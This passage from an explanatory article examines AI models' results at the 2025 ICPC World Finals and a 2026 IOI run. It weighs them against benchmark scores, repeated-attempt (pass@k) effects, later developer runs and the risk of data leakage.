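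NVIDIA's run was unofficial, the IOI did not supervise it, and it used a great deal of computation. For each problem, the system could generate up to 1,800 programs over five rounds. It submitted ten per round and used their scores to guide the next round, with as many as 760 of NVIDIA's processors running at once. Ficek and colleagues say that the system and the pupils did not compete with equal resources. After the contest, they ran a less specialized version five times. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7, so the system usually beat the best pupil but could still have lost on a bad run.

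Student teams have not yet had a rematch. ICPC had scheduled the 2026 World Finals in Dubai for 15–20 November but now gives the dates as 4–9 April 2027.

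## What benchmark tests and repeat runs show about the result

In June 2025, less than three months before the finals in Baku, two groups of researchers published test results that made a perfect score look unlikely. In one set of tests, no model solved any hard problem. In the other, which used problems from past World Finals, the best model reached the gold threshold in one contest out of 13. These results are compatible with those from Baku because the researchers measured what a model could do in one to five attempts, whereas the companies could make many attempts, run the programs and choose which to submit.

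### Two benchmarks from June 2025

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests, each saved before solutions appeared online. It groups them by Codeforces difficulty rating, which is the rating of a contestant with an even chance of solving the problem. Problems rated up to 2,000 are easy, those up to 3,000 are medium, and the rest are hard. With one attempt per problem and no tools, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

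To find out why models fail, the researchers compared 125 rejected programs from o3-mini, another OpenAI model, with 125 from humans of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Also, 45 more of its programs than of the humans' failed the examples in the problem statement. A contestant can catch these failures by running the program. The model could not run its programs in this test, but both systems in Baku could.

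*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, is closer to the contest in Baku because it includes 146 problems from the World Finals of 2011 to 2023. Each model wrote five programs per problem. The best model, again o4-mini at its high setting, got 25% of its programs right and produced at least one correct program for 44% of the problems. A forecast based on the 44% figure would have been about five of the 12 problems in Baku. The model reached the gold threshold only for the 2012 finals, where it solved eight problems. It solved three from the 2023 finals, where gold required nine.

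The comparison with medalists is a little unfair to the models. The benchmark leaves out problems whose tests are missing, and it has only five problems for 2018, when a gold medal required solving eight. But it also helps the models by allowing every program 30 seconds and unlimited memory. Neither flaw is large enough to explain the gap between five problems and 12.

### What extra attempts can do

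The number of attempts is part of the explanation. If each attempt at a problem has the same chance *p* of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 2% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Pass@k measures this chance of at least one success. To estimate it, researchers generate more than *k* programs, count the correct ones and calculate how often a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them.

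In results that OpenAI published in February 2025, a model solved a Codeforces problem rated 3,400 for difficulty in 143 of 1,162 attempts, or 12%, which gives a 73% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Zheng and colleagues would have classed that problem as hard, so their result of zero did not mean that models could never solve such problems. But the model failed all 1,162 attempts at each of three other problems, rated 3,000 to 3,500, where ten or even 100 attempts would have been unlikely to help.

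For the same reason, the formula cannot turn a benchmark average into a forecast. If o4-mini had had a 25% chance on every old World Finals problem, it would have solved 77% of them in five attempts. It actually solved 44%, because it solved some problems nearly every time and others never. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that ten attempts raised the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting from 1,793 to 2,334, but the model still solved no hard problems. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with several attempts and access to a terminal. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the tools account for most of the remaining difference.

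A contestant must also find the correct program among the wrong ones. If each program has a 2% chance of being correct, submitting them at random takes 50 submissions on average. The 49 rejections add 980 minutes of penalty time, but the ICPC would still count the problem as solved. The IOI allows only 50 submissions, so the same approach would fail there about 36% of the time.

OpenAI's system needed only 20 submissions in Baku, but models tested a few months earlier were poor at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* reports how often models ranked a correct program above an incorrect one when judging their own programs. Guessing would score 0.5. The model that was best at programming, o4-mini, scored only 0.63, while a version of GPT-4o that rarely solved anything scored 0.84. GPT-4o may have had the easier task, since its few correct programs probably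 came from easy problems. Even so, a score of 0.63 would be little help in finding two correct programs among 100.

### Newer models and the hard problems

The models also improved, though less on the hardest problems than one might expect from the Baku scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for newer models on two sets of LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the first seven months of 2025. GPT-5.2, a successor to the GPT-5 model that competed in Baku, solved 75% of the medium problems in the first set and 60% in the second. It scored 5.9% and 23.1% on the hard problems, which correspond to one of 17 problems and three of 13.

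DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored zero on both sets of hard problems but solved ten of the 12 from Baku. Although it had more attempts at the Baku problems, these results suggest that a model can reach a gold-level score at the World Finals, which requires solving only nine or ten problems, without being able to solve the kind that Zheng and colleagues class as hard.

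Codeforces ratings are a poor guide to these differences. Yang and colleagues give GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,590, while ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives the same model 3,148. By the Elo formula, a player with the higher rating would beat one with the lower rating about 96% of the time. The two companies simulated different rounds and may have used different settings.

### Later runs on the Baku problems

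Several developers have since tried the Baku problems with their own models:

| Model | Developer | Programs per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 32 | 10 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | ByteDance | 8 | Gold level |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | NVIDIA | Up to 1,000 | 10 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | NVIDIA | Up to 200 per round, five rounds | 9.4 on average |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | NVIDIA | Up to 200 per round, five rounds | 9.6 on average |

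Within three months, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale matched Google DeepMind's total of ten solved problems. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model had no tools or internet access, and the test kept to the contest's time and attempt limits. The company discarded programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, as well as answers which stated that the problem had not been solved. The model then solved the ten problems with 14 submissions in total, including seven problems on the first submission. It has open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

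Nemotron-Cascade 2 reached the same score in March 2026 with 30 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's model. It relied more on repeated attempts. NVIDIA generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them and submitted those that remained to an online judge with the official tests. Eight problems took at most 100 submissions each, but problems A and I took more. The rejections on those two problems alone would have added at least 4,000 minutes of penalty time. Yang and colleagues put the model in fourth place, behind the three teams that solved at least ten problems.

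The same model does much worse with one attempt per problem. Ficek and colleagues measured its success rate on the Baku problems at 42%, or about five of the 12, so repeated attempts roughly doubled its score. The best of the ten models they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 69.6%, or 8.4 problems, so none averaged nine with one attempt at each.

The researchers then ran two of their own models through rounds of feedback, much as NVIDIA did during the 2026 IOI, with up to 200 programs per problem in each round. The larger model averaged 9.0 problems after one round and 9.6 after two, but gained nothing in the next three. Its score on IOI problems rose for more rounds. The researchers suggest this is because the ICPC's all-or-nothing verdicts carry less information.

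ByteDance Seed allowed its model the fewest attempts. Seed2.0 Pro had eight per problem, without tools or feedback, on the World Finals problems and those of four regional ICPC contests in China. It solved 73% of the problems overall, under the official tests and limits, and reached gold level in all five contests. A problem counted as solved if any of the eight programs passed (pass@8), so the model did not have to choose among them. However, submitting all eight would add at most 140 minutes to a problem's penalty time, so the result is much closer to a contest score than a pass@1,000 figure would be.

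These runs suggest that gold-level scores at the World Finals do not depend on secret models or anything unique to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but they do not show that every leading developer could achieve such scores. On AetherCode, another benchmark of contest problems, ByteDance Seed reports 73.8% for GPT-5.2, 60.6% for its own model and 57.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 31.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The low score may reflect Anthropic's priorities. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* suggests that the company may have optimized an earlier Claude model for general software engineering at the expense of contest problems.

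OpenAI's perfect score has also been harder to match. The DeepSeek model and Nemotron-Cascade 2 both failed on Problems B and G, which appear to be the two that Gemini missed. Both solved Problem C, and DeepSeek's model did so on its first submission. This supports the view that C was easier than the students' results suggested, although by then there was another possible explanation for the models' success.

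### Problems that were already public

Google DeepMind had published the main idea of Gemini's solution to Problem C in September 2025, and both companies had released their programs. A model trained later may have learned from this material. The presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data is called data leakage. It was not a concern for the live runs in Baku, but it affects how far the results of later runs can be trusted.

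The website Codeforces hosts World Finals problems from 2011 to 2024 with complete tests, according to *A-ProS* (2026), which also used 200 problems from recent Codeforces rounds to reduce the risk that models had seen the problems in training. In *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, o4-mini solved 53% of the problems from 2011 to 2016 within five attempts, but only 35% of those from 2017 to 2023. Earlier exposure could explain this difference, or the older problems may simply have been easier. The model still failed on more than half of the 146 problems, most of which had been public for years, so exposure to a problem does not guarantee a solution.

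The results on Problems B and G also suggest that DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's models did not simply memorize the published programs. OpenAI's accepted programs for both problems were public before the two companies reported their results, yet neither company's model solved these problems. Memorization should have let the models solve these two as well, unless their training data predated the release.

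The cleanest evidence on leakage comes from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, before anyone outside the contest's organization should have seen the problems. Ficek and colleagues found that it solved 45.8% of the Baku problems in a single attempt, slightly more than Nemotron-Cascade 2. Leakage is therefore not needed to explain a single-attempt score at that level. A model that had not seen the problems might also have solved nine or ten of them with as many attempts as NVIDIA used, although that depends on how its chance of success varied from problem to problem.

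Ficek and colleagues removed the Baku problems from their own training data, which makes their runs more convincing than most. But they started from existing models and trained them on solutions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, wrote for other problems. Their filter could not remove whatever those models had already learned about the contest.

A later run is easier even for a model that has never seen the problems, because its developer can test several ways of generating and selecting programs, repeat a run that goes badly, and report the version that worked best. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to choose their methods before seeing the problems and had one five-hour contest to use them. NVIDIA worked under the same constraints in its unofficial run during the 2026 IOI, but not in its runs on the Baku problems.
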